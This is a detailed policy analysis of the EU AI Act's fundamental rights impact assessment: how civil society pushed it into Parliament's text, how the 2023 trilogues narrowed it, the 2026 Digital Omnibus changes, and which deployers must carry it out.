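# The EU AI Act's Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment: How It Was Won and How It Was Narrowed

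## How a civil society demand entered the Parliament's text

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted the final version in 2024. Article 27 requires some organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Before they first use a system, they must assess how that use may affect people's fundamental rights. The Commission's proposal did not include this requirement. Civil society organisations began asking for it in 2021, and the Parliament added it to its version of the law in June 2023.

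The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, places its main obligations on "high-risk" systems, requires some transparency from systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other AI alone. The FRIA concerns the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration.

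The provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it, the company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The Commission's proposal and the early campaign papers call the deployer the "user", a word many readers take to mean the person in front of the screen. The Parliament replaced it with "deployer" in 2023.

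The rights are chiefly those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. The Charter protects privacy and personal data, but also non-discrimination, asylum, fair working conditions, social assistance, good administration and a fair trial. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argues that AI can affect others too.

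The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, each settle a position on the proposal. Negotiators for the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council vote on the result. Inside the Parliament, members called rapporteurs steer each proposal. They draft a report suggesting changes, collect colleagues' amendments and broker compromises. The AI Act had two lead committees, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties, so it had two co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and Dragoş Tudorache of the liberal Renew group.

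### The older assessments behind the FRIA

Human rights impact assessment (HRIA) comes from business and human rights, where the main reference is the guiding principles that the United Nations endorsed in 2011. A company, or a consultant it hires, identifies the people whose rights a project may harm and proposes remedies. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), the most detailed legal study of the duty's roots, cites the 2014 assessment of the Bisha mine in Eritrea as an example. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, notes that companies have mostly turned to HRIA after a situation had already become critical, and that they are free to choose which of the proposed measures to adopt.

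Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before they process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This wording is broad enough that, while the AI Act was being drafted, opponents of the FRIA called it superfluous. Mantelero replies that, in practice, organisations carrying out DPIAs pay minimal attention to rights other than data protection. When they do consider another right, they justify their decision in data protection terms, so a reader cannot easily see how they weighed discrimination or access to social support, for example.

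The FRIA covers every fundamental right that a system may affect, as an HRIA does. Like a DPIA, it comes before use and, in Mantelero's reading, obliges the deployer to act on what it finds. He warns against simply copying HRIA models, because a mine affects many rights in one place, while an AI product is often used in many places and affects only a few rights in each. He makes an exception for smart-city projects and for large language models, which can affect almost any right. The narrower scope usually makes the work easier, but the law also calls for some measurement of risk, which traditional HRIA does not provide.

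### What the Commission left out

The April 2021 proposal put most of the work on providers. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider had to show through a conformity assessment that the system met the law's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses in Annex III, the provider could carry out this assessment itself.

Deployers had much less to do. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), a paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and eight partner organisations, summarises their duties under Article 29 of the proposal as following the provider's instructions, making sure the data are relevant, and monitoring the system. Under the Commission's text, which appears beside the Parliament's changes on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, deployers also had to use the provider's information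 in any DPIA that data protection law required. The proposal therefore left the examination of the place of use to data protection law, with the weakness just described.

Suppose two towns use the same program, with the same error rate, to estimate how likely it is that an application for housing benefit contains false information. The first town uses the score to decide which files its staff read first, and a person decides every case. The second stops payments to everyone above a certain score until they prove their entitlement. A mistake in the first town wastes half an hour of a clerk's time, while a mistake in the second can leave a family unable to pay its rent, and if the mistakes fall mostly on recent migrants, there is also a problem of discrimination. The provider's conformity assessment would be identical for both towns, and nothing in the proposal obliged either of them to assess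 how the program would affect its own residents' rights as a whole.

EDRi and its partners used a different example, a facial authentication system that meets every technical requirement but still amounts to disproportionate surveillance when installed in a particular shopping centre. They also argued that if the law assumes providers can fix every problem in advance, it gives large technology firms the job of judging risks to rights, whether or not they have the expertise or interest to do it, and lets them set the terms on which public services run.

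### From a position paper to the plenary vote

The demand is some months older than the joint statement that made it prominent. On 23 July 2021 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), based in The Hague, published its first position on the proposal. *ECNL Position Statement on the EU AI Act* (Wisniak, Skoric and Fanucci, 2021) recommended that deployers carry out human rights impact assessments because, it argued, they know the context best. They should do so before deployment and continuously afterwards, in close consultation with the people affected. Each assessment should begin, and if necessary end, with three questions: whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the technology achieves it, and whether a less intrusive way exists. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), a submission dated 3 August, made a similar demand for high-risk systems and added that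 deployers should publish the result.

On 30 November 2021 a much larger group took this up in the civil society coalition's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works, the European Disability Forum, Bits of Freedom, Fair Trials, the migrants' rights network PICUM and the consumer body ANEC drafted the statement. The statement gives the number of signatories as 114, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* as 115, EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) as 120 including EDRi, and later coalition papers as 123, presumably because organisations kept signing. ECNL did not help draft the statement but signed it, as its *Calling for an EU AI Act that puts fundamental rights first* (2021) records.

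By then the "human rights" assessment of the summer had become a "fundamental rights impact assessment" (FRIA), using the EU's own constitutional term for such rights. The civil society coalition asked that deployers carry one out before every deployment of a high-risk system. Deployers would have to identify the groups of people likely to be affected and assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, accessibility for people with disabilities, the environment and the wider public interest. They would then upload the results to the public EU database of high-risk systems, which under the Commission's plan would have held information only from providers. For lower-risk systems, the signatories wanted deployers to be encouraged and supported to carry out an assessment, but not required to.

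ECNL wanted to go further. In April 2022 it published its *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), which it presented in *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments* (2022). The amendments covered all AI systems and divided the work between providers and deployers. Most providers and deployers would complete only a short checklist, but those of high-risk systems would make a detailed assessment, which providers would do as part of the conformity assessment. A deployer that could not find adequate ways to address the risks could not use the system. The Commission would adopt a standard method, with rules on consulting outsiders and publishing the main findings.

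ECNL expected the objection that this would cost too much. It pointed to a pilot in which Facebook and the policy programme Open Loop had tested an impact assessment framework with ten European start-ups. It also cited the work of standards bodies and the many public bodies that already had to produce DPIAs and could add to them. None of this shows what a full assessment would cost a town council or a small firm, and a test with ten start-ups is weak evidence about public deployers.

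The co-rapporteurs' draft report, released on 20 April 2022, almost five months after the joint statement, left out the FRIA that the campaign had asked for. It did give deployers new duties on data quality and human oversight, make public authorities register their use of high-risk systems, and oblige deployers to tell people when such a system helped to make a decision about them. The civil society coalition's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022) welcomed these changes but called the FRIA the "crucial obligation" that was missing.

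Other members of the Parliament were already working on related ideas. That spring, in a set of committee amendments (European Parliament, 2022), Miapetra Kumpula-Natri proposed a recital on behalf of the S&D group calling on the EU to consider a separate directive on AI impact assessments in the workplace. The decisive text, Amendment 1671, came on 13 June 2022. It was a complete article headed "Fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk AI systems", and Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, lists it under the German Green member Sergey Lagodinsky.

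When the two committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June, the S&D and several other groups backed an assessment before the use of any high-risk system, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Benifei's own draft report had left it out ten weeks earlier, but he now called it "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal". Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact* reported that on 11 January 2023 the co-rapporteurs discussed adding it to their compromise amendments. The civil society coalition's *European Parliament Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023) repeated the demand in April, before the votes. The committees adopted the negotiating position in May, as SCL's *MEP committees adopt draft negotiating mandate for AI Act* (2023)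 briefly describes, and the full Parliament approved it on 14 June 2023, with the FRIA as a new Article 29a.

### Whose achievement was it?

The wording of the documents supports much of the account in which civil society asked for the assessment and the Parliament adopted it. Lagodinsky's amendment opens with a sentence taken almost word for word from the 2021 joint statement, including the phrase "assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, its accessibility for persons with disabilities". The list that follows matches the one ECNL had published ten weeks earlier too closely to have been written independently. Both lists include "geographic and temporal scope", effects on marginalised people and environmental impact.

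Much of Lagodinsky's Amendment 1671 reappears in Article 29a, which shows signs of more than one source. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, an undated coalition draft, gives the bodies that a deployer consults six weeks to reply. Article 29a also sets a reply period, but Amendment 1671 does not. Article 29a also contains an item on governance and complaint-handling that is missing from the coalition's draft but appears in Lagodinsky's version on Parltrack as item (j). The item is still lettered (j) in the Parliament's final list, although that list has no (i). The lettering may be an editing accident, but it looks more like a leftover from cutting and pasting. It suggests that whoever prepared the compromise had both the amendment and the coalition's wording, perhaps through other members' amendments.

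Shared wording shows where a text came from, but not why a majority voted for it. The co-rapporteurs omitted the FRIA in April 2022, and Benifei defended it in June, after the coalition had protested and colleagues had tabled the idea. This sequence is consistent with the view that pressure worked, but his group had its own reasons to want the FRIA, and he credited nobody outside the Parliament in his remarks in Agence Europe.

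The idea predated the organisations' demand. HRIA was an established practice, and Mantelero had published a version of it for AI with Maria Samantha Esposito in 2021. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had issued a report on AI and fundamental rights in 2020, which Mantelero cites among the works that apply risk thinking to rights. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which all EU states belong, had consulted governments, companies and others on how to regulate AI, and Wisniak and colleagues reported that respondents preferred HRIA to other instruments. Wisniak and colleagues had an interest in reading the results that way, but the consultation shows that the proposal was circulating well before November 2021. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, says that it had called for strong fundamental rights safeguards since the Act was conceived.

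The Dutch government had gone furthest in practice. Its interior ministry had developed IAMA, an assessment model for human rights and algorithms. On 30 March 2022 the minister for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, asked an audience in Brussels whether the AI Act's duties for developers and the privacy duties for deployers were enough. EDRi quoted the speech in its paper and wrote that the model "requires" public authorities to make assessments. That word is probably too strong, because at about the same time Dutch members of parliament were approving a motion to make such assessments mandatory. The civil society coalition cited that motion too. The campaign treated the Dutch case as proof that a government could accept the idea, but the case also means that the Parliament could have found a model without the campaign.

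Lawyers' accounts of the duty's origin tend to omit the campaign. Mantelero calls the FRIA an achievement of the Parliament against a Commission proposal that stressed fundamental rights without adequately protecting them. *Fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act* (2024), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes the Parliament's version as building on the assessments in the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. AWO's legal opinion on the proposals (2023) traces them to the way the Act placed most burdens on providers while promising respect for fundamental rights. These accounts are compatible with the documents of 2021 and 2022, but they leave out how the duty was drafted. It is probably fairest to say that many people had the idea, the coalition turned it into a duty on deployers and supplied most of the words, and members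 of the Parliament, including Lagodinsky and later Benifei, made it the Parliament's position. This evidence cannot establish whether the votes would have been there without the campaign, though the April 2022 draft suggests that the co-rapporteurs would not have started with such a duty on their own.

Even the Parliament did not give the coalition everything it had asked for. Its text required only public bodies and certain large companies to publish a summary of their results. In July 2023, during the trilogues, the coalition's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (2023) again called for publication by all deployers, public and private.

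## What the final negotiations removed

When the Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023) praised a text that "obliges companies and public institutions to assess the impact" of high-risk systems. The deal that negotiators reached in December exempted most of those companies and weakened the duty for everyone still covered. A public body no longer had to consult anyone, and it could start using a system without a plan for reducing the harms it had found.

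Three texts show what the negotiations removed and when. The first is the Parliament's Article 29a, which is on EUR-Lex. The second is a draft that Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2023, sent to the other governments on 24 November, twelve days before the last round of talks. It is part of an internal note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The third is the final article, which the EU adopted in 2024 and the Commission reproduces in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*.

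| Element | Parliament's Article 29a, June 2023 | Spanish draft, November 2023 | Final Article 27, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Every deployer of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies and private providers of services of general interest, with the same exception | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems, with the same exception |
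| Description of the use | Purpose, place and period | Situations, internal procedures, period and frequency | Deployer's processes, period and frequency |
| People affected | Categories of people and groups | Part of the description of the use | Categories of people and groups |
| Check against fundamental rights law | Yes | No | No |
| Risks | Foreseeable impact on rights, and specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable groups | Specific risks to vulnerable people | Specific risks to the groups the deployer has identified |
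| Environmental impact | Yes | No | No |
| Response to risks | Detailed mitigation plan | Measures if the risks materialise | Measures if the risks materialise |
| Governance | Human oversight, complaint-handling and redress | Human oversight | Human oversight, internal governance and complaint mechanisms |
| No mitigation plan | No use, and notice to the provider and the authority | No rule | No rule |
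| Participation | Notice to stakeholders, involvement of affected groups, six weeks for replies; small and medium-sized firms exempt | None | None in the article; optional under Recital 96 |
| Publication | Summary from public authorities and certain large companies | None in the article | None in the article |
| Notice to the authority | During the assessment | Results, on a template | Results, on a template |
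| When circumstances change | New assessment | "Necessary steps" | Update of the information |

### A shorter list of deployers and a thinner assessment

Article 29a applied to organisations of every size and sector. A supermarket chain that bought a program to rank job applicants would have had to assess the program's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 drops this requirement for the supermarket chain but keeps it for a municipal hospital using the same program. Private firms remain covered if they provide public services. Mishcon's *Recital 96*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, links these services to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing. Private firms are also covered if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

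The Parliament required nine elements "at a minimum". Article 27 describes "an assessment consisting of" six, which a deployer can easily read as a complete list. The sentence introducing the six elements mentions fundamental rights, but none of the elements does. The deployer must still obey fundamental rights law, but it no longer has to check and record that this particular use complies.

The biggest change in substance concerns mitigation. Under the second paragraph of Article 29a, a deployer that could not identify a detailed plan to mitigate the risks could not use the system and had to inform both the provider and the national supervisory authority. The deployer wrote and judged the plan itself, and the paragraph set no limit on how much risk could remain, so a poor plan would probably have satisfied the wording. But the rule would have stopped a deployer that had no plan, and the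 authority would have learned of the problem before anyone was harmed.

Article 27 contains no such rule, and instead of the plan it requires deployers to describe the measures they will take if the risks materialise. Under the Parliament's text, a town that scores benefit claims would have had to write down how it would keep wrong scores from stopping people's payments, whereas the letter of the final text requires it to write down what it will do once payments have stopped. Mantelero reads the FRIA as obliging deployers to act on what they find, which would close some of this gap, but the article does not state this obligation explicitly.

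The Parliament's version would also have required deployers to examine marginalised and vulnerable groups separately. The final version requires them to analyse the risks to whichever groups they have identified as affected. This is broader in one respect, because it covers everyone affected. But a town that defines the affected group as "applicants for housing benefit" may never notice that most of the errors affect recent migrants.

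Article 29a would have required deployers to notify the authority and relevant stakeholders, and to involve representatives of the people affected "to best extent possible". Its examples were equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection agencies and the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations). These bodies would have had six weeks to reply. Small and medium-sized firms could have skipped this step, but not the assessment itself. The final Act retains only a line in Recital 96 that deployers "could involve" such groups where appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties.

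The Parliament wanted public authorities and certain large companies to publish a summary of their assessments. It also wanted any DPIA required by data protection law to be published as an addendum. Article 27 contains no publication requirement. Annex VIII requires most public authorities to enter a summary of their findings in the EU database when they register a system, but this requirement does not extend to the companies.

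### The bargaining from June to December 2023

The member states had agreed on the Council's position in December 2022, and it contained no FRIA. CDT, a digital rights organisation, reported that on 29 June 2023, two days before taking over the Council presidency, Spain asked the other governments where they stood on several disputed points, including the FRIA.

Spain first suggested accepting the duty in an earlier Council of the EU note, dated 10 July, for the sake of a "comprehensive compromise". It attached several conditions. Only public-sector deployers would carry out the assessment, and it would cover only matters that other legal duties, such as the DPIA, did not. Where the provider already had obligations on risk management, data and information for deployers, the deployer would only check that the provider had met them, then concentrate on the "residual risks" the provider had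 not mitigated. The six-week consultation would become voluntary or be dropped. Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* reported the offer days before the trilogue of 18 July.

The FRIA and support for innovation were the two political topics on the agenda for that meeting. The presidency later recorded a compromise on most of the innovation topic. It did not mention the FRIA in its account of the meeting, in a Council of the EU note of 17 October, or list it among the topics for the trilogue of 24 October. Some discussion went on inside the Council, where Spain circulated a paper on fundamental rights on 13 October, according to *AI Act* (2023), a press report reposted on a Portuguese consumer law blog.

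By 24 November the presidency was telling the governments that it was "absolutely necessary to include some form of the fundamental rights impact assessment" if they wanted an overall agreement with the Parliament. It offered a "light version", "relatively light and easy to comply with". Since July it had added private providers of services of general interest to the list of deployers and replaced the consultation with a notice of the results to the market surveillance authority. Its draft left out the mitigation plan, the ban on use without such a plan, the publication of a summary, and the check against fundamental rights law. A parallel column of the same Council of the EU note still has that check in square brackets, usually a sign that negotiators had not settled it.

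The note also describes the FRIA as "closely linked" to the disputes over banned practices and exceptions for the police. The presidency reported that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on the bans, and it proposed to keep almost all the police exceptions. The note records no explicit trade, but the way it groups these subjects suggests that the Council could concede a light FRIA without giving up much, while holding firm on surveillance.

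Credit and insurance do not appear in the November draft but do appear in the provisional text that the Council released on 26 January 2024, which Technology's Legal Edge analyses. Negotiators therefore added them in those nine weeks, most likely during the final trilogue that began on 6 December. The presidency's notes do not explain who proposed them or what the other side received in return, and the law firm's post mentions only "an intense set of negotiations" over the groups covered. One plausible explanation is that the Parliament wanted to keep some purely commercial uses, and that banks and insurers, already closely supervised, were the easiest to accept.

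The Parliament recovered a little more in the same period. The final article again lists the people affected as a separate element, and it mentions internal governance and complaint mechanisms, which the November draft had left out. However, the reference to vulnerable people was in that draft but is not in the final article.

### What campaigners asked for in the meantime

In a July 2023 statement, which Amnesty International published as *EU Trilogues*, 150 organisations asked for more than the Parliament had voted for. They wanted every deployer, public or private, to publish its assessment and to "meaningfully engage civil society and affected people" in it. They also wanted an assessment before each deployment, while Article 29a required one only for the first use.

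In September a group of academics joined in with an appeal, which Gianclaudio Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero and Vincenzo Tiani launched through the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre. *The Brussels Privacy Hub launches an appeal to approve a fundamental rights impact assessment* reports over 100 signatures, and by 27 September the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) counted more than 150. The signatories asked for clear parameters, public summaries, the participation of affected people, and a role for independent public authorities in the assessments or in auditing them. They wanted the duty to cover both public and private institutions. Mantelero later criticised Article 27, and because he had campaigned for a stronger version he is not a neutral observer of the outcome, though this doesn't make his criticism wrong.

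More than sixty organisations followed with an open letter on 28 September. Liberties' *Civil Society Calls on EU Legislators* names the drafters as Liberties, the European Civic Forum and ECNL. In the full letter, available in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators*, the organisations ask for assessments of all high-risk systems, including those used by the police, with findings that the public can read and comment on.

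The letter also identified a way to avoid the duty outside Article 29a. Both the Council and the Parliament had changed Article 6 to let a provider decide that its system was not high-risk, even if it was intended for a listed use. The signatories pointed out that this decision would also remove the deployer's obligations. A police force could then avoid the assessment because of its supplier's decision.

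On 23 October, the eve of the fourth trilogue, twelve organisations wrote to Benifei and Tudorache. Their letter, Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), urged them to resist attempts to dilute the FRIA, which it counted among the "key achievements" of the Parliament's position. But most of the letter was about biometric surveillance, predictive policing, migration and national security. This gave the Parliament's negotiators a good idea of which issues their outside allies would put first if they had to choose.

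Pressure also came from the other side. The Avaaz petition *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act* accused technology companies, which the campaign group opposes, of lobbying hard against requiring private companies to carry out assessments. Spain's July offer would have exempted them from this requirement, but that does not show that their lobbying produced the offer.

### The arguments over a narrow duty

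According to the presidency, the governments objected mainly that a further assessment of the same system would repeat work already required and add to the burden. Providers already had to manage risks, control the quality of their data and inform deployers, and deployers already had to carry out DPIAs.

The reply on DPIAs is fairly convincing. Mantelero observes that they barely examine rights other than data protection. Technology's Legal Edge, which has no campaign to defend, also concludes that DPIAs deal with a single right "at least in practice" and are unlikely to cover what the FRIA requires. After five years of the GDPR, there was little reason to expect organisations to start doing their DPIAs properly, even if a government could answer that they should.

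The argument from providers' duties holds for some harms but not others. If a program makes too many mistakes about people with foreign names, the provider can measure and correct this, and the deployer might reasonably look only at what remains. If the harm comes from cutting off payments because of a score, the provider may never learn of it. The negotiators seem to have accepted part of this point. Article 27 requires the deployer to take the provider's information into account, but it doesn't adopt Spain's proposal to confine the assessment to residual risks.

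The burden on firms is a stronger objection. The law firm's post points out that a full assessment requires knowing two European courts' case law on rights as different as asylum and the freedom to run a business, which in-house lawyers may not know. This would be a serious burden for an employer with thirty staff and one piece of recruitment software. The Parliament had exempted such firms only from the consultation.

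Mantelero replies that a vaguer text makes compliance harder, because organisations must work out for themselves what the law requires. In March 2024 the lawyers could not tell exactly which organisations the duty covered, or whether a deployer had to examine every right or only those most at risk, which supports his point. But his argument is about the wording, so it applies only to organisations that still have the duty, and not to a supermarket chain that has none. It supports fuller instructions for public bodies and banks, but leaves open whether every employer should have been covered.

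Whether the line between public and private deployers is justified depends on what the assessment is for. If its purpose is to discipline public power, the line makes sense, because the Charter binds public authorities and generally does not bind private companies. If its purpose is to protect people from serious harm, the line is arbitrary, since losing a job because of a faulty ranking does as much harm at a private firm as at a public authority. Covering credit and insurance fits only the second purpose and makes it difficult to explain why private recruitment is excluded, so the final list looks more like the result of a bargain than of a principle. The EU did not regard such duties as unsuitable for private companies, since the Digital Services Act, as the September letter had already noted, obliges very large online platforms to assess risks.

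### Verdicts on the result

In 2024, business lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge saw the compromise as a demanding duty with unclear limits. They warned that not all deployers would be equipped for it, that no one had yet produced an effective method for turning a technical description of a system into an analysis of rights, and that much would depend on the template that the AI Office, the European Commission's department for the Act, was to draw up.

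Mantelero, writing that August, was more forgiving of the legislators than his campaigning might suggest. He thought the Act accepted some side effects to avoid scaring off investment, as first laws on a new technology usually do. He also noted that other assessment procedures in the Act included concern for fundamental rights. But he called the lack of models for carrying out fundamental rights impact assessments the "elephant in the room".

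When the EU reopened the Act, some industry actors proposed abolishing the FRIA altogether, according to ECNL's *AI Omnibus*. The organisations that had once asked for much more now defended Article 27 as it stood. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI of 2026, kept Article 27 but lets deployers refer to relevant parts of their DPIA instead of repeating them. ECNL welcomed the outcome and pointed out that it had recommended such cross-references itself, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warned that they might become "a shortcut that narrows FRIAs to data protection risks".

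## Who must carry out the assessment and what the law requires

No organisation has to carry out an FRIA yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force six days before the original deadline, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from the law firm White & Case. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The law changed the rules on the DPIA and the official template, but not the list of deployers or the six elements of the assessment.

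### Which organisations the duty covers

Whether a deployer must carry out an assessment depends on what kind of organisation it is and what it uses the system for. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess every Annex III system they use, except safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the supply of water and electricity. Other deployers must assess only the credit and insurance systems that negotiators added at the end of the negotiations. Article 27 does not apply to AI systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

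| Case | FRIA required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A municipality uses a program to allocate housing benefit | Yes | It is a public body, and Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits |
| A private hospital ranks patients in its emergency department | Probably | Annex III lists emergency triage, and the hospital probably provides a public service |
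| A bank scores loan applicants | Yes | The duty covers every deployer of a credit scoring system |
| A bank scans payments for fraud | No | The Annex III entry on creditworthiness excludes the detection of financial fraud |
| A supermarket chain screens job applicants | No | Recruitment is a high-risk use, but the chain is neither a public body nor a provider of public services |
| A water utility uses AI to keep the pressure in its pipes safe | No | Article 27 excludes safety components in critical infrastructure |

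A private hospital is the hardest case, because the Act does not define "private entities providing public services". Recital 96, in Mishcon's copy, lists healthcare among its examples. On a broad reading, the duty depends on the kind of service, so it covers every private hospital, even one whose patients all pay for themselves. On a narrow reading, it covers only hospitals that do work for the state or with state money. A hospital that treats publicly insured patients is covered on both readings. The same doubt affects housing, another of the recital's examples, where a charity that lets subsidised flats is more clearly covered than a landlord who charges market rents.

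Whether the hospital must do a FRIA also depends on what it ranks patients for. Annex III lists emergency triage no matter who runs it, but its entry on access to healthcare services covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. A private hospital that uses AI to rank its own waiting list for hip replacements may therefore not have to do a FRIA, even if it provides a public service.

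For public bodies and private providers of public services, the wording of Article 27 bases the duty on which organisation uses a system, not on whether the system helps deliver the public service. Read literally, it requires a private hospital to assess even a program that ranks applicants for cleaning jobs. A water utility's pressure system is exempt, but its recruitment software is not if the utility is publicly owned or provides a public service. Any water utility, whoever owns it, also needs an FRIA if it scores customers' creditworthiness before offering them payment plans.

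The exception for fraud detection applies only to the entry on creditworthiness, so a bank can rely on it, but a municipality that looks for false benefit claims cannot. Even a bank would have trouble arguing that its system only detects fraud if it used the fraud alerts in loan decisions.

A deployer can also escape the duty if the system's provider decides that the system is not high-risk, through a loophole in Article 6 that campaigners criticised in 2023 and the final Act kept. The provider may decide this if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people, so most programs that score benefit claimants cannot use the exemption. Providers must still register these decisions, but the Digital Omnibus on AI removed the short summary of their reasons from the public entry. Authorities can request the full reasoning, but journalists and claimants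 now see only which condition the provider relied on. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) had asked in 2025 for this filter to be applied clearly and narrowly, and for its use to be closely monitored.

### What the deployer has to write down

The six elements are easier to follow with an example. Take the town from the first section that stops housing benefit payments because of a risk score. Under the article as AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, the town would have to set out:

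- (a) the process in which it will use the system, in line with the provider's intended purpose: which staff receive the scores, and at what score payments stop;
- (b) the period and frequency of use, such as every new application for the next three years;
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, which should include the applicants' children as well as the applicants;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, such as rent arrears or discrimination, taking into account what the provider has said about the system's accuracy and known risks;
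- (e) how it will put human oversight into practice under the provider's instructions, for example who may overrule a score;
- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

Element (d) requires information that the town may not have. To find out whether errors fall mostly on people of a particular ethnic origin, it may need data to which the GDPR gives special protection. The Digital Omnibus on AI now lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and under safeguards such as pseudonymisation and early deletion. It does not require them to look for bias, so a town can choose not to check.

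The town must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. It must update the information if it "considers" that any of the elements has changed, but the article sets no date for a review. ENNHRI's 2025 statement, *10 key recommendations for Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, treats this rule as support for periodic assessments throughout a system's life. Those would be good practice, but the article relies on the deployer to notice changes, and a deployer can easily miss errors that affect people who rarely complain.

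In "similar cases" a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The article does not define similarity, but the FRIA's purpose suggests that the uses must be alike, not just the software. Twenty schools that use one program in the same way could reasonably rely on one assessment. The town in the example would be wrong to borrow the assessment of a neighbour that uses the same program only to decide which files its staff read first, because the harm comes from stopping the payments.

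A deployer will often have to do a DPIA for the same system. The original paragraph 4 provided that where the DPIA already met one of the obligations, the FRIA would "complement" it. The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced this sentence with the permission to cross-refer or copy, under the same condition. The town can therefore reuse its description of the process and perhaps its account of human oversight, but not an analysis of discrimination, because its DPIA contains none. ENNHRI had cited the original paragraph as confirmation that a DPIA cannot replace an FRIA. That conclusion should still hold, because the new text implies that the deployer conducts a separate FRIA, but the text now supports it less explicitly.

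### Systems already on the market

The postponement widens an existing gap in the Act's coverage. Under Article 111, if a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to the provider and its customers only once the design changes significantly. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI add that the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. On this wording, a bank could start using a credit scoring system in 2029 without an FRIA if another bank had bought the same model before December 2027 and the design had not changed significantly since.

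Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A municipality that already scores benefit claims can therefore continue for more than three years without an assessment. Banks and insurers have no such deadline. Many credit scoring models probably change often enough to lose the exemption, though a provider that wants to keep it has a reason to call each change minor.

### Can a bad result stop the deployment?

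Suppose the town finds that its program will wrongly stop payments to hundreds of families, most of them migrants, and that it cannot prevent this. Article 27 requires the town to notify the market surveillance authority of the result, but does not say what it must do next. The town does not need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply. The GDPR is stricter. If a DPIA shows a high risk that an organisation cannot reduce, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing, and the authority can prohibit it.

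Mantelero argues that a deployer cannot accept an unjustified high risk to fundamental rights. The Charter supports this view, at least for public bodies, because Article 52 requires any limitation of a right to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. If a town records that its plan would seriously and unjustifiably interfere with residents' rights, it has in effect acknowledged that the plan is unlawful.

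The main difficulty for this view is that element (f) covers measures for "the materialisation of those risks". Mantelero regards the FRIA as preventive, so he does not read the phrase as permission to wait until someone has been harmed. Recital 96 gives his reading some support, because it includes human oversight among the possible measures, and a deployer has to organise oversight before the system starts running.

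Article 26, on deployers' general duties, probably provides a firmer legal basis. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk to fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions, must inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use. The risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, and the deployer is the first to judge whether it does. The rule seems meant for systems already in operation, but it would be strange if a deployer could lawfully start using a system that it had to suspend the same day. This argument also applies to banks and insurers, which the Charter generally does not bind.

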